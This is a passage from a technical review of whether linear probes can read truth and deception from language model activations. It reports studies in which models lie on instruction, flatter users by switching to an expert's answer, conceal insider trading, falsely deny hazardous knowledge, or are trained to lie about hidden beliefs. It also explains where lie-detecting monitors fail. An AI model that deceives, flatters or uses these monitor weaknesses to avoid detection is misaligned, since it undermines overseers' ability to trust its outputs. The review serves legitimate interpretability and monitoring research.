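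The weighted-sum experiment is good evidence that each task has a component of its own, since no mixture of the other six probes could supply it, but it doesn't exclude a weaker shared component. Azizian and colleagues also found that adding up the seven probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven tasks, and they argue that overlapping probes would have interfered with each other. That would be true of probes that point in opposing directions, but probes that share a positive component reinforce it when added, as in the example of a small shared component in the section on varied data.

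Their plots of the activations are also weak evidence. Most tasks form separate clusters, and the difference between right and wrong answers is small by comparison. But the clusters reflect the shift μₖ of the additive model, which doesn't affect the AUROC within a task, so they can't explain the losses by themselves.

Azizian and colleagues tried to set a threshold on six tasks so that the probe would accept at most 30% of the wrong answers on the seventh. They compared a default threshold with two versions of conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to choose a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. The guarantee depends on new data resembling the labelled examples.

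| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted, mean | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Right answers accepted, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Standard conformal prediction | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Multi-task conformal prediction | 9% | 23% | 24% |

With the default threshold, the probe accepted 52% of right answers and 34% of wrong ones, so on average it still partly separated the two on a new task. Only the multi-task version reliably accepted fewer than 30% of wrong answers, but it also rejected three quarters of the right ones.

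Transfer within one skill can be much better. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes small neural networks trained to predict whether the model's reasoning would end in a correct answer. A network trained on GSM8K worked almost as well on OlympiadBench, a different maths dataset, as one trained on OlympiadBench. The gap was slightly larger when a network trained on OlympiadBench was tested on GSM8K.

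### Moving a direction between multiple-choice tasks

Comparing right and wrong answers to the same multiple-choice question avoids confusing the truth of an answer with the model's knowledge of the question. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used such questions to compute correctness directions for ARC-Challenge (science questions), MMLU-Biology and TruthfulQA in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each of 50 questions, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right one, then averaged the differences. No pair of directions had a cosine similarity above 0.31, and most were below 0.17.

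They then used the ARC direction to score answers on other tasks and chose the answer with the highest score. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with choosing the model's most probable answer.

| Test task | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (training task) | +24.3 | +20.3 | +6.3 |
| MMLU-Biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
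| MMLU-Chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| MMLU-World History | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA, with its own direction | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |

The ARC direction worked nearly as well on biology as on its own task, although in Qwen it was almost perpendicular to the direction computed from MMLU-Biology. It also beat the MMLU-Biology direction, which gained 7.7 points in Gemma and nothing in Qwen. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the biology direction's weaker results to MMLU's small validation sets, which have only 10 to 30 examples per subject. Noise in the biology direction may therefore explain part of the low cosine similarity between the two directions.

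The losses on HellaSwag are also hard to interpret, since directions computed on HellaSwag itself did worse than the baseline in Gemma and Llama. HellaSwag's own direction helped only in Qwen, by about 6 points, while the ARC direction hurt. TruthfulQA is the best example of a task-specific direction. Its own direction gained at least 25 points more than the ARC direction in every model, so the models' activations contained a strong signal that the ARC direction mostly did not capture.

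The benefit disappeared when Armstrong and colleagues moved from offered answers to ones the model wrote. They had a model write five answers to each TriviaQA question and used the ARC direction to choose one. Accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's first choice and 46.7% for choosing a correct answer whenever there was one. They attribute this to format, because the ARC answers were short and the written ones were full sentences of varying length. Written answers are also harder to tell apart because every candidate is plausible to the model.

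### Two sources of the correctness signal

Even on factual questions, a probe may draw on more than one signal. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect wrong answers from 12 models on four question-answering datasets. They then reran each example while blocking attention from later tokens to the key words of the question. They called an example question-anchored if the probe's prediction changed and answer-anchored if it stayed the same.

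Sorting examples this way guarantees some difference between the groups, so the follow-up tests matter more. When Luo and colleagues replaced the question's subject with one from another question, the probe's prediction changed much more often on question-anchored examples than on answer-anchored ones. When they removed the question, the probe's output for answer-anchored examples hardly changed.

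If a signal remains when the question is removed, it can't come from checking whether the answer fits the question, unless the answer repeats the question's content. It may instead reflect something in how the answer is written, such as signs of a guess. The answer-anchored examples also had lower accuracy and involved more obscure subjects, which suggests that this signal matters most when the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

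Two datasets with different shares of obscure subjects would then give probes with different mixtures of the two signals, even if both datasets are trivia questions. Luo and colleagues trained separate probes for the two groups and combined them with a third that predicts which group an example belongs to. In Llama-3-8B, this raised the AUROC on each dataset by 3 to 4 points over a single probe. The gain is modest, so the single probe already captured most of both signals. They tested each dataset separately and didn't check whether the two probes transfer better than one.

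### Why the studies reach different conclusions

| Study | Training data | Test data | Standard of comparison | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues | Simple statements | Offered and sampled answers | Chance | To all tasks, strength moderate where measurable |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Questions the model got right or wrong | The same, on other topics | Stated confidence, question text | To facts and simple sums, not to word problems |
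| Orgad and colleagues | The model's own answers | Its answers on other tasks | Output scores | Mainly between similar skills |
| Azizian and colleagues | The model's own answers | Its answers on other tasks | Probe trained on the test task | Mainly among general questions |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Offered answers to science questions | Offered answers, and written answers to trivia | Probability of each answer | Mixed, and none to written answers |

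Much of the disagreement comes from the papers' different standards of comparison. Suppose a transferred probe has an AUROC of 0.65 on a task where the output scores reach 0.70 and a probe trained on the task reaches 0.90. Bao et al. would report a success, while Orgad et al. and Azizian et al. would report a failure.

The training data also differ. Datasets of simple statements are balanced and mostly cover well-known facts, whereas a model's mistakes depend on what makes each task hard for it. A model may get a trivia question wrong because it never learned the fact, and a word problem wrong because it made an error in the second step. Even if the model represents the truth of statements in a single way, there is no strong reason to expect both kinds of failure to produce the same pattern in the activations.

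The studies also used different layers. Bao and colleagues used layer 12 of 32, while Azizian and colleagues used the last layer and one about three quarters of the way through. The last layer mainly serves to predict the next token, so a general signal could be weaker there, but Azizian and colleagues got similar results at the earlier layer, which suggests that this isn't the main cause. Most of the evidence on transfer comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found the strongest and most consistent signal in the largest model they tested, Llama 3.3 70B, so the other studies might have found better transfer in larger models.

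None of these studies trains a probe on simple statements and tests it on the answers a model writes for Azizian and colleagues' seven tasks. That experiment would show whether the failures come from the tasks or from training on mistakes. It should compare right and wrong answers to the same question, so that a probe can't score well just by detecting which questions are hard.

Retraining a detector takes few labelled examples when its task is known in advance. Armstrong and colleagues needed 50 labelled questions per task, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got robust results from 160. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) selects useful vectors from inside the model's layers instead of training a probe. Selecting them with 30 labelled examples from the target task generally worked better than transferring a selection made with a full training set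 from elsewhere. Fitting a detector to a known task doesn't help with monitoring general conversation, because the operator can't know which task comes next.

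## Do truth directions carry over to lies and to unfamiliar wording?

Probes trained on plain true and false statements carry over well to other kinds of plain statement. They often fail on lies, especially when a model gives in to a user or denies something it knows. True and false statements also become harder to tell apart when typos, translation or odd word order make the text unfamiliar. Some of these failures come from the labels rather than the direction, because "false" can mean factually wrong, contrary to the model's own view, or contrary to what the user asked for.

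### Five kinds of truth

The five kinds of statement that Ying and colleagues compared in Llama-3.3-70B look like this.

| Kind | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
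| Ethical | The right verdict on an action, "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong" | The opposite verdict |

Gemini-3-Pro wrote the first four sets, with about 1,200 statements in each, and Ying and colleagues removed ambiguous ones by hand. In these sets, the user asks for a fact and the experimenter supplies the statement as the probed model's reply. The probe reads the average activation over that reply. The ethical set has 4,000 short examples from an existing dataset.

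Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of statement and transferred well to the others, with 0.99 from definitional to empirical. Some of this transfer could come from detecting the word "not". The false statements are edited versions of true ones, and one type of edit adds "not", so the word appears mostly in false statements in all four generated sets. The ethical set is a partial check because "This is not wrong" is correct for some actions and incorrect for others, and the probes transferred there too.

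### When the user expects a falsehood

Ying and colleagues built the set with inverted expectations by putting a request to play a dishonest person before ordinary true and false statements, so a true statement counts as a lie and a false one as honest. Probes trained on the five kinds of statement scored about 0.55 on this set, and a probe trained on this set scored about 0.28 on the five kinds.

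A score of 0.28 is what one would expect if the labels had partly reversed. Suppose that factual truth contributes t to an activation and that doing what the user asked contributes o. When the user asks for a fact, a true statement is also the obedient one, so true and false statements lie at ±(t + o). After a request for dishonesty, the obedient statement is the false one, so the "honest" examples lie at o − t and the "lies" at t − o. The two truth directions are then t + o and o − t, and their dot product is

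(t + o) · (o − t) = |o|² − |t|²

This has the same form as the product of the affirmative and negated directions in the section on negation. Transfer reverses when factual truth is the stronger feature and works when obedience is stronger. With the difference of means, transfer would be above chance both ways or below chance both ways. Ying and colleagues used logistic regression, which can weight t and o differently in each set, so their results of 0.55 one way and 0.28 the other are compatible with this account.

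The probe from the inverted set would score 0.72 if used to detect factual falsehood. The account also suggests how the probe trained on all domains could work on the inverted set. An equal mixture of plain facts and inverted examples gives (t + o) + (o − t) = 2o, so factual truth cancels out. The separation of t and o is a hypothesis, but it is plausible because von Klinski and colleagues found an obedience confound in earlier lie detectors.

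The same ambiguity affects experiments that instruct a model to answer wrongly. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge statements with one word, "True" or "False", under neutral, honest and deceptive instructions. On affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers matched the facts 97% of the time under the neutral instruction and 10% under the deceptive one. Linear probes predicted the model's upcoming answer under all three instructions. Long and colleagues infer that the factual signal survives the deceptive instruction and that later layers switch the answer.

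That inference needs another test, because each instruction had its own probe. When 90% of answers are reversed, a probe for the answer is almost the same as a probe for the fact with its sign changed. Training a probe under the neutral instruction and testing it under the deceptive one would distinguish the two. If that probe still followed the facts, the factual signal would have survived along the same direction.

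The table shows how a perfect detector of factual truth, with no interest in obedience or intent, would score on each set.

| Test set | What counts as the positive class | AUROC of a perfect fact detector |
|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of statement | A true statement | 1 |
| Inverted expectations | A false statement, as the user requested | 0 |
| Orders to answer wrongly, if the model always complies | The answer "True", given to false statements | 0 |
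| Flattery, if the model's first answer was right | Keeping that answer | 1 |

Only the flattery set tests whether the direction itself carries over, because there the label still agrees with factual truth.

### Flattery

To build the flattery set, Ying and colleagues first asked the model multiple-choice science and maths questions from MMLU and took its answer as its real view. They then repeated each question with a short biography of an expert, such as a physics professor, who states a preferred answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted the switch as a lie. The honest control uses the same question and biography, but the expert prefers the model's original answer. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe can't tell lies from honest answers by detecting agreement.

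Llama-3.3-70B switched its answer in 8.5% of cases. Probes trained on the five kinds of statement scored only about 0.55 on these switches, and the result was similar when Ying and colleagues kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly. In those cases the new answer is both false and contrary to the model's first answer, so a mismatch of labels can't explain the low score.

Other explanations remain. The model may store this kind of falsehood along a different direction, as Ying and colleagues conclude. It may also have come to treat the professor's answer as true, since deferring to a professor is often reasonable. A probe that tracks what the model currently treats as true would then correctly classify the new answer as sincere and score close to chance. Ying and colleagues found that the model switched answers less often when it was confident, but a sincere change of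 view would also produce that pattern. A probe trained on the flattery set itself scored above 0.95, so the activations distinguish the two cases, but the probe could be detecting a conflict between the expert's answer and the model's.

The remaining explanation is the answer format. The reply is a sentence such as "I believe the best answer is (D)", in which only the letter gives the answer, but the probe averages over every token. Testing the same probes on the same questions without any expert would show how much of the loss comes from the format. Bao and colleagues' probes transferred to MMLU answers in a smaller model, though those probes used a single token.

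### Base and chat models

Companies train a base model to predict text, then train it further into a chat model that acts as a helpful assistant. Ying and colleagues repeated the flattery test on base and chat versions of three Llama models. They trained the probes on the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements, but not the ethical ones.

| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
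| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The chat score for the 70B model is higher than the 0.55 above, probably because these probes used different training data and a stronger penalty. Ying and colleagues attribute the gap to the later training and argue that it may help explain why chat models flatter users more than base models do.

The comparison supports the first claim better than the second. The gap appears in all three Llama models, and the same layer was best for the base and chat versions of each, so a poor choice of layer doesn't explain it. However, the comparison includes only the base model and the finished chat model, so it can't show which of the stages between them is responsible. It also can't show whether the change in the activations causes flattery or merely accompanies it. Testing intermediate versions of one model could show whether transfer drops before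 flattery rises.

The content of the test may also differ between the two models. If the examples of flattery come from each model's own answers, the base and chat versions change their answers on different questions, and the chat model may defer sincerely more often. The effect also depends on the probe's penalty, as the Qwen results in the section on estimators show. Even 0.74 is still weak, so later training can't be the only reason that probes trained on facts miss flattery.

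### Probes trained to detect deception

Researchers who want to catch lies often train probes on deception directly. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) introduced a three-step method that most later work copies or uses as a baseline.

1. Place the same simple factual statement in the model's mouth twice, once after an instruction to act as an honest person and once after an instruction to act as a deceptive one.
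2. Discard the last five tokens, leaving for example "The blue whale is the", so that the probe never sees whether the claim is true.
3. Train a logistic regression on the remaining activations to tell which instruction came first.

A perfect detector of factual truth would score 0.5 on this training data, because the text is identical in both classes. The method therefore finds a direction for being instructed to deceive, which may be unrelated to a truth direction.

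Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe worked well on tests where nobody had told the model to lie, such as one where it hid insider trading. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes this as transfer from instructed to spontaneous deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the AUROCs as above 0.96. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute for *Did you lie?* (2026) and found a discrepancy in the code that sets the threshold. Correcting it lowered the share caught to 73.2% but didn't affect the AUROC.

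Natarajan and colleagues tested the method on ten sets of Gemma 2 9B's own replies. The mean AUROC was 0.689. The highest was 0.984, on a set where the model had explicit instructions to convince the user of a falsehood, and the lowest was 0.374, on a set where a role pressured the model to misstate facts it knew. Probes trained on each set separately reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations nearly always contained the information needed to tell lies from honest replies.

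Some of the errors again look like confusion between truth and obedience. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation. It answers a question about software faults truthfully, but the probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. The probe also flagged a lot of harmless fiction as deceptive.

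They then replaced the generic honest and deceptive instructions with 16 pairs, each for one type of deception, such as concealment or bluffing. Using the best pair for each test set raised the mean AUROC to 0.797, but they picked those pairs using the test labels. A single probe chosen on separate data reached 0.721. The best pair on one half of a test set was also the best on the other half in 45% of trials, compared with 6% by chance, so the match between instruction and type of lie is partly real. On the set where the generic probe scored 0.374, the best pair scored 0.697, which is still far from reliable.

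Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, and the choice of factual statements explained only 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues take this as evidence that the probes detect an intent to deceive. But the two classes differ only in the instruction, so the choice of instruction was likely to matter most whatever the probes detected. Probes that detected traces of the instruction's wording, or a change of persona, would give the same result.

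### Kinds of lie that the probe has not seen

Probes transfer easily to lies about a new subject, as the perfect transfer between geography, science and history in *Rift* showed, but transferring to a new kind of lie is much harder. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, then tested them on four other kinds of lie from an existing benchmark. The table gives the AUROC of a logistic regression probe at two depths of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The last column is for probes trained on the test set's own labels, using activations after the follow-up question "Was your last response deceptive?".

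| Lie | 20% depth | 66% depth | Trained on the same set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 to 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 to 0.95 |

On the last kind of lie, five types of probe scored between 0.12 and 0.19, including the difference of means and a probe that uses Bürger and colleagues' truth and polarity directions. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents a direct fabrication and a false denial of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways.

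A simpler explanation is that the probe responds to how the reply sounds. The deceptive replies in the training data make claims they shouldn't, and a model admitting that it knows how to make a weapon sounds more like those replies than a model cautiously saying it doesn't. Moustafa and colleagues think the gap between their synthetic training data and the test prompts contributes to the reversal. The same probe scored 0.35 in Gemma-2-27B, so the strength of the reversal depends on the model. Training on all three kinds of lie together was never the best choice, which is consistent with the section on varied data because none of the three reverses the confound.

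The labels for lies are also uncertain. Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false in that conversation. They note that some earlier work counts a reply as a lie if the model shows the contrary belief in any context. But a model that answers a hazardous question correctly in a test may not retrieve the answer when someone asks whether it knows how, so its denial may not be a lie under their definition. They report label errors in these hazardous-knowledge datasets.

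### Lies that training puts into a model

Cooney and colleagues also checked whether models trained to lie believe what they deny. They surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that the models do. A model trained to deny a fact may have come to believe the denial or may repeat it as a reflex, and in either case a probe that found no lie would be right.

They therefore trained 13 new models from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, and kept only replies where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. One model believes the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when it translates the user's sentence into French, but when asked, it says it has no information about the user's gender. The table compares detectors' median results across models on lies requested by a prompt and lies produced by training. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy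 on lies and the accuracy on honest replies.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Part of the first probe's drop in balanced accuracy comes from its threshold. If scores for lies and honest replies followed normal distributions of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 with the best threshold, but the probe got 0.52. The threshold came from ordinary chat replies, and questions about a model's hidden behaviour apparently shift all the scores. The rest of the drop comes from the probe ranking lies against honest replies less accurately, since its AUROC fell by 0.16.

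Cooney and colleagues trained a fresh probe for every model, so the drops in performance don't come from applying an old direction to new weights. They also tested the hidden belief about gender by putting the instructions in the prompt, with no special training. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method was still close to chance, so it fails on this kind of lie whether the lie comes from training or from a prompt. The probe on the follow-up question had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 in the prompted test, which suggests that its drops in performance on the trained models come from training.

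Prompted lies may be easier to detect in larger models. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, detection improved with general capability, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 for the four detectors tested. Cooney and colleagues had no comparable range of models trained to lie, so the trend may not hold for lies that models weren't prompted to tell.

### Typos, translation and unusual word order

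A truth direction might also fail on honest text that is merely written strangely. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements in five ways: typos, stray punctuation, machine translation into French and Spanish, negation, and the word order of the film character Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"). They measured how unfamiliar the result was by its perplexity,

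perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁ … uᵢ₋₁))

where u₁ to u_N are the statement's tokens and P is the probability that the model gives each one. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens.

Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered set, unlike most of the studies above, so they measured whether truth was still readable at all, not whether an old direction still worked. On Azaria and Mitchell's simple statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 and got worse as perplexity rose. The slope of AUROC against perplexity for a small neural network probe was −0.43 on those statements, −0.77 on OpenBookQA's science questions and −1.76 on MMLU. Across models, the slope on the simple statements ranged from −0.07 for Gemma-3-4B to −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B. Haller and colleagues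 call these slopes standardised, but a slope standardised on both axes can't exceed 1 in size, so it is safer to use them for ranking than to read them as amounts of AUROC lost.

Negation did not harm the retrained probes, as the two-direction account predicts. Translation barely changed perplexity but noticeably lowered AUROC. By contrast, Bürger and colleagues' probes lost only a few points of accuracy when applied to German without retraining. Poor machine translation may explain some of the difference, because a mistranslation can change a statement's truth value without changing its label. A random typo in a name or a number can do the same.

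The models' own judgement also got worse. When Haller and colleagues asked the models directly whether each statement was correct, the slope for Llama 3.1 8B's answers on the simple statements was −0.64, steeper than for the probes. Their labels record whether a statement is true in the world, so if a model no longer recognises a misspelt fact, a probe that reads the model's view will not match the label. They found similar slopes on MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form, so ignorance of the facts can't explain the result, but the model may still have failed to recognise those facts in altered form.

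They chose each probe's layer on the unaltered statements. A misspelt sentence may take more layers to interpret, as equations do in Poulis and colleagues' experiments, so some of the lost signal might reappear in later layers. A monitor trained once on clean text will usually lose more of the signal than these retrained probes.

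## What does the angle between two probes show?

The angle between two probes shows how differently they weight the numbers in an activation. It doesn't show whether they score texts differently, because activations barely vary along most directions, and weights along those directions hardly affect the scores. A cosine that accounts for this variation predicts how well a probe transfers to a new context much better than the plain angle does. However, computing it requires labelled data from the new context, and it doesn't explain why a probe fails there.

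### Why the ordinary cosine misleads

Cosine similarity is convenient because it needs only the two probes' weight vectors and no test data. Researchers also use it to study whether a model stores truth in one way or several, which a transfer score alone doesn't show.

But the ordinary cosine counts all directions equally, however much the activations vary along them. Activations in Llama-3.3-70B have 8,192 dimensions, and Ying and colleagues put the effective dimensionality of their data at fewer than 100 (less than 200 in their appendix). Suppose two probes have identical weights, of length 1, along the directions in which the activations vary, and unrelated weights, of length 3, along thousands of directions in which they hardly vary. The cosine between the probes is about 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, yet their scores for any given text are almost the same.

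Probes can easily end up with such weights. The C⁻¹ in linear discriminant analysis enlarges the weights along low-variance directions, including any sampling error there. Logistic regression with a weak penalty can have a similar effect. In Ying and colleagues' data, the ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs of domains. It was near zero both for definitional and empirical statements, where transfer was almost perfect (0.99), and for flattery and definitional statements, where transfer was poor (0.60).

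The ordinary cosine also depends on how each activation coordinate is scaled. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares safety directions in a base model and its successor. For one model, the raw cosines ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which part of the data produced the directions, because a few coordinates with very large values dominated the cosines. The paper therefore divides both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations before comparing directions.

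### A cosine weighted by the data

The covariance-weighted cosine, or Mahalanobis cosine similarity, of two probes w_A and w_B is

(w_A·Σw_B) / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data, true and false together. If Σ were the same in every direction, this would be the ordinary cosine.

Suppose activations have two uncorrelated components, the first with variance 100 and the second with variance 1. The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they point in roughly opposite directions. Their cosine weighted by the covariance is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, because the first component varies much more and largely determines both probes' scores. For example, the activations (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1) have exactly this covariance. The first probe scores them 13, 7, −7 and −13, and the second scores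 them 7, 13, −13 and −7.

| Activation | Score along (1, 3) | Score along (1, −3) |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | 13 | 7 |
| (10, −1) | 7 | 13 |
| (−10, 1) | −7 | −13 |
| (−10, −1) | −13 | −7 |

The two probes agree on the sign of every score, because the first number dominates and both give it the same weight.

The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two columns of scores. To see this in general, let μ be the mean activation. The covariance of the two scores is the average of

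(w_A·(x − μ)) (w_B·(x − μ))

over the test data. The weights are constants, so they come out of the average, which leaves w_A·Σw_B. In the same way, the variances of the scores are w_A·Σw_A and w_B·Σw_B. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives the correlation, which is the formula above. Each probe's threshold adds a constant to its scores and has no effect.

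Since Σ comes from the test data, the same two probes can agree in one context and disagree in another. In a second context where both numbers had variance 1, the weighted cosine of (1, 3) and (1, −3) would be −0.8. The ordinary cosine has one value for each pair of probes, so it can't explain why a probe transfers from one task to another but not back.

Two probes with highly correlated scores can still differ in how well they separate true statements from false ones. Suppose that the statements in the table are true when the second number is +1 and false when it is −1. The probe (1, 3) then has an AUROC of 0.75 and (1, −3) has an AUROC of 0.25, although their scores have a correlation of 0.83. We can draw conclusions about transfer only if we know that one of the two probes being compared works on the test data. Here (0, 1) separates the statements perfectly, and its weighted cosine is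 0.29 with (1, 3) and −0.29 with (1, −3). The negative sign correctly shows that (1, −3) usually scores false statements above true ones.

### Why the weighted cosine predicts transfer

Ying and colleagues measured the cosine between each transferred probe and the probe trained on the target domain, weighted by the target domain's covariance. This weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

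Three of the same researchers, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), extended the result in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*. They used 24 datasets on truthfulness, gender classification and general language tasks such as sentiment and topic. They split each target dataset in half, estimated the covariance and the target probe on one half, and measured the AUROC on the other. The table gives the R² for three versions of the cosine. The middle version uses the variance of each number in the activation but ignores the correlations between them.

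| Model and data | Weighted cosine | Variances only | Ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truthfulness | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general language tasks | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Putting every number on the same scale is therefore not enough. In real activations, the low-variance directions are combinations of many numbers, and finding them requires the full covariance matrix.

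The theory behind the fit is short. Let δ be the difference of means in the target domain, C the covariance within its classes, and w the transferred probe. Define

z = (w·δ) / √(w·Cw)

which is the gap between the average scores of true and false statements, divided by the spread within each class. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve, the AUROC is Φ(z/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best linear probe for the target domain is C⁻¹δ, and Σ turns this filter back into a multiple of δ, as the section on estimators showed. Its weighted cosine with w therefore also depends on w only through z. When the best probe separates the classes almost completely, the weighted cosine is close to

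z / √(4 + z²)

This is also the correlation between w's scores and the true/false labels, since the scores of a near-perfect probe are practically the labels themselves.

| z | AUROC | Weighted cosine | ½ + cosine/√π |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.24 | −0.45 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Both measures flatten out at nearly the same rate as z grows, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line. Its slope at the centre is 1/√π, or about 0.56, for any task.

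The R² of 0.98 is less surprising than it looks because the AUROC and the weighted cosine both measure how well a probe's scores follow the labels in the target domain. This is especially clear in the role-play dataset, which has 371 examples. A probe with 8,192 weights can separate half of them perfectly whatever their labels are, so the target probe's scores on that half may be little more than a copy of the labels.

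Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte acknowledge that the method needs labelled data from the target domain, and anyone with that data can measure the AUROC directly. They suggest getting the target probe from an unsupervised method such as CCS, which would remove the need for labels. But CCS doesn't identify which end of its direction is true, so a probe that transfers well would look the same as one that is completely reversed.

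The straight line fit less well in two cases. When the target probe was a difference of means, R² fell to 0.79, because that direction can be far from the best classifier. In simulations with classes of very unequal size, R² fell to 0.84. This matters for monitoring, where lies are presumably rare.

The weighted cosine doesn't show why two probes disagree. A low value could mean that truth lies along another direction in the target domain, that the transferred probe learned a confound, or that the target probe did.

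### Are truth directions orthogonal across tasks?

Azizian and colleagues claim that truth directions are orthogonal across tasks, based partly on ordinary cosines between logistic regression probes. They call two probes near-orthogonal when the cosine is below 0.5. But the activations have 3,584 dimensions, and the cosine between random directions in that space has a standard deviation of 1/√3584, or about 0.017. A cosine of 0.2 would be about 12 standard deviations above chance, so many pairs of probes that clearly have something in common count as near-orthogonal.

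They also attribute the drop in performance to the low similarity. Ying and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 between cosine and transfer (an R² of 0.35, compared with the 0.56 and 0.98 above). They argue that it is only moderate because the ordinary cosine is a poor measure. Their results make this likely, but nobody has yet reported weighted cosines for Azizian and colleagues' seven tasks.

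A better measure of the angle would not change the evidence that the probes transfer poorly, which comes from their AUROCs. If the linear relationship holds for those tasks, a transferred AUROC of 0.65 corresponds to a weighted cosine of about 0.27. The angle is weak evidence that the model represents truth separately for each task.

Two perpendicular probes can detect the same truth signal. If a true statement adds (1, 1) to the activation, a false one subtracts it, and each number has independent noise with standard deviation 0.2, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both excellent probes. Their ordinary cosine is 0, but their weighted cosine is 0.96. Something similar happens in Llama-3.3-70B, where the first five general directions found by Ying and colleagues are perpendicular by construction and all classify truth accurately across domains.

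Even the directions that truth adds to the activations can share a component and still be perpendicular. For example, the affirmative and negated truth directions share t_G, but they are perpendicular when t_G and t_P are equally long.

Perpendicularity is more informative when both directions are differences of means. Along a direction δ_A, the gap between the average true and false scores in context B is δ_A·δ_B, so if the cosine is exactly zero, the averages are equal and the transferred probe should be near chance. With a small nonzero cosine, the probe can still transfer well. If δ_B has length 20, the cosine is 0.1 and the noise along δ_A has standard deviation 1, then z = 0.1 × 20/1 = 2, for an AUROC of 0.92. This may partly explain why Armstrong and colleagues' direction from science questions worked on biology although it was nearly perpendicular to the biology direction in one model.

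Two differences of means can also share a useful component even when the cosine between them is small. Averaging over many contexts recovers that component, as in the earlier example with templates.

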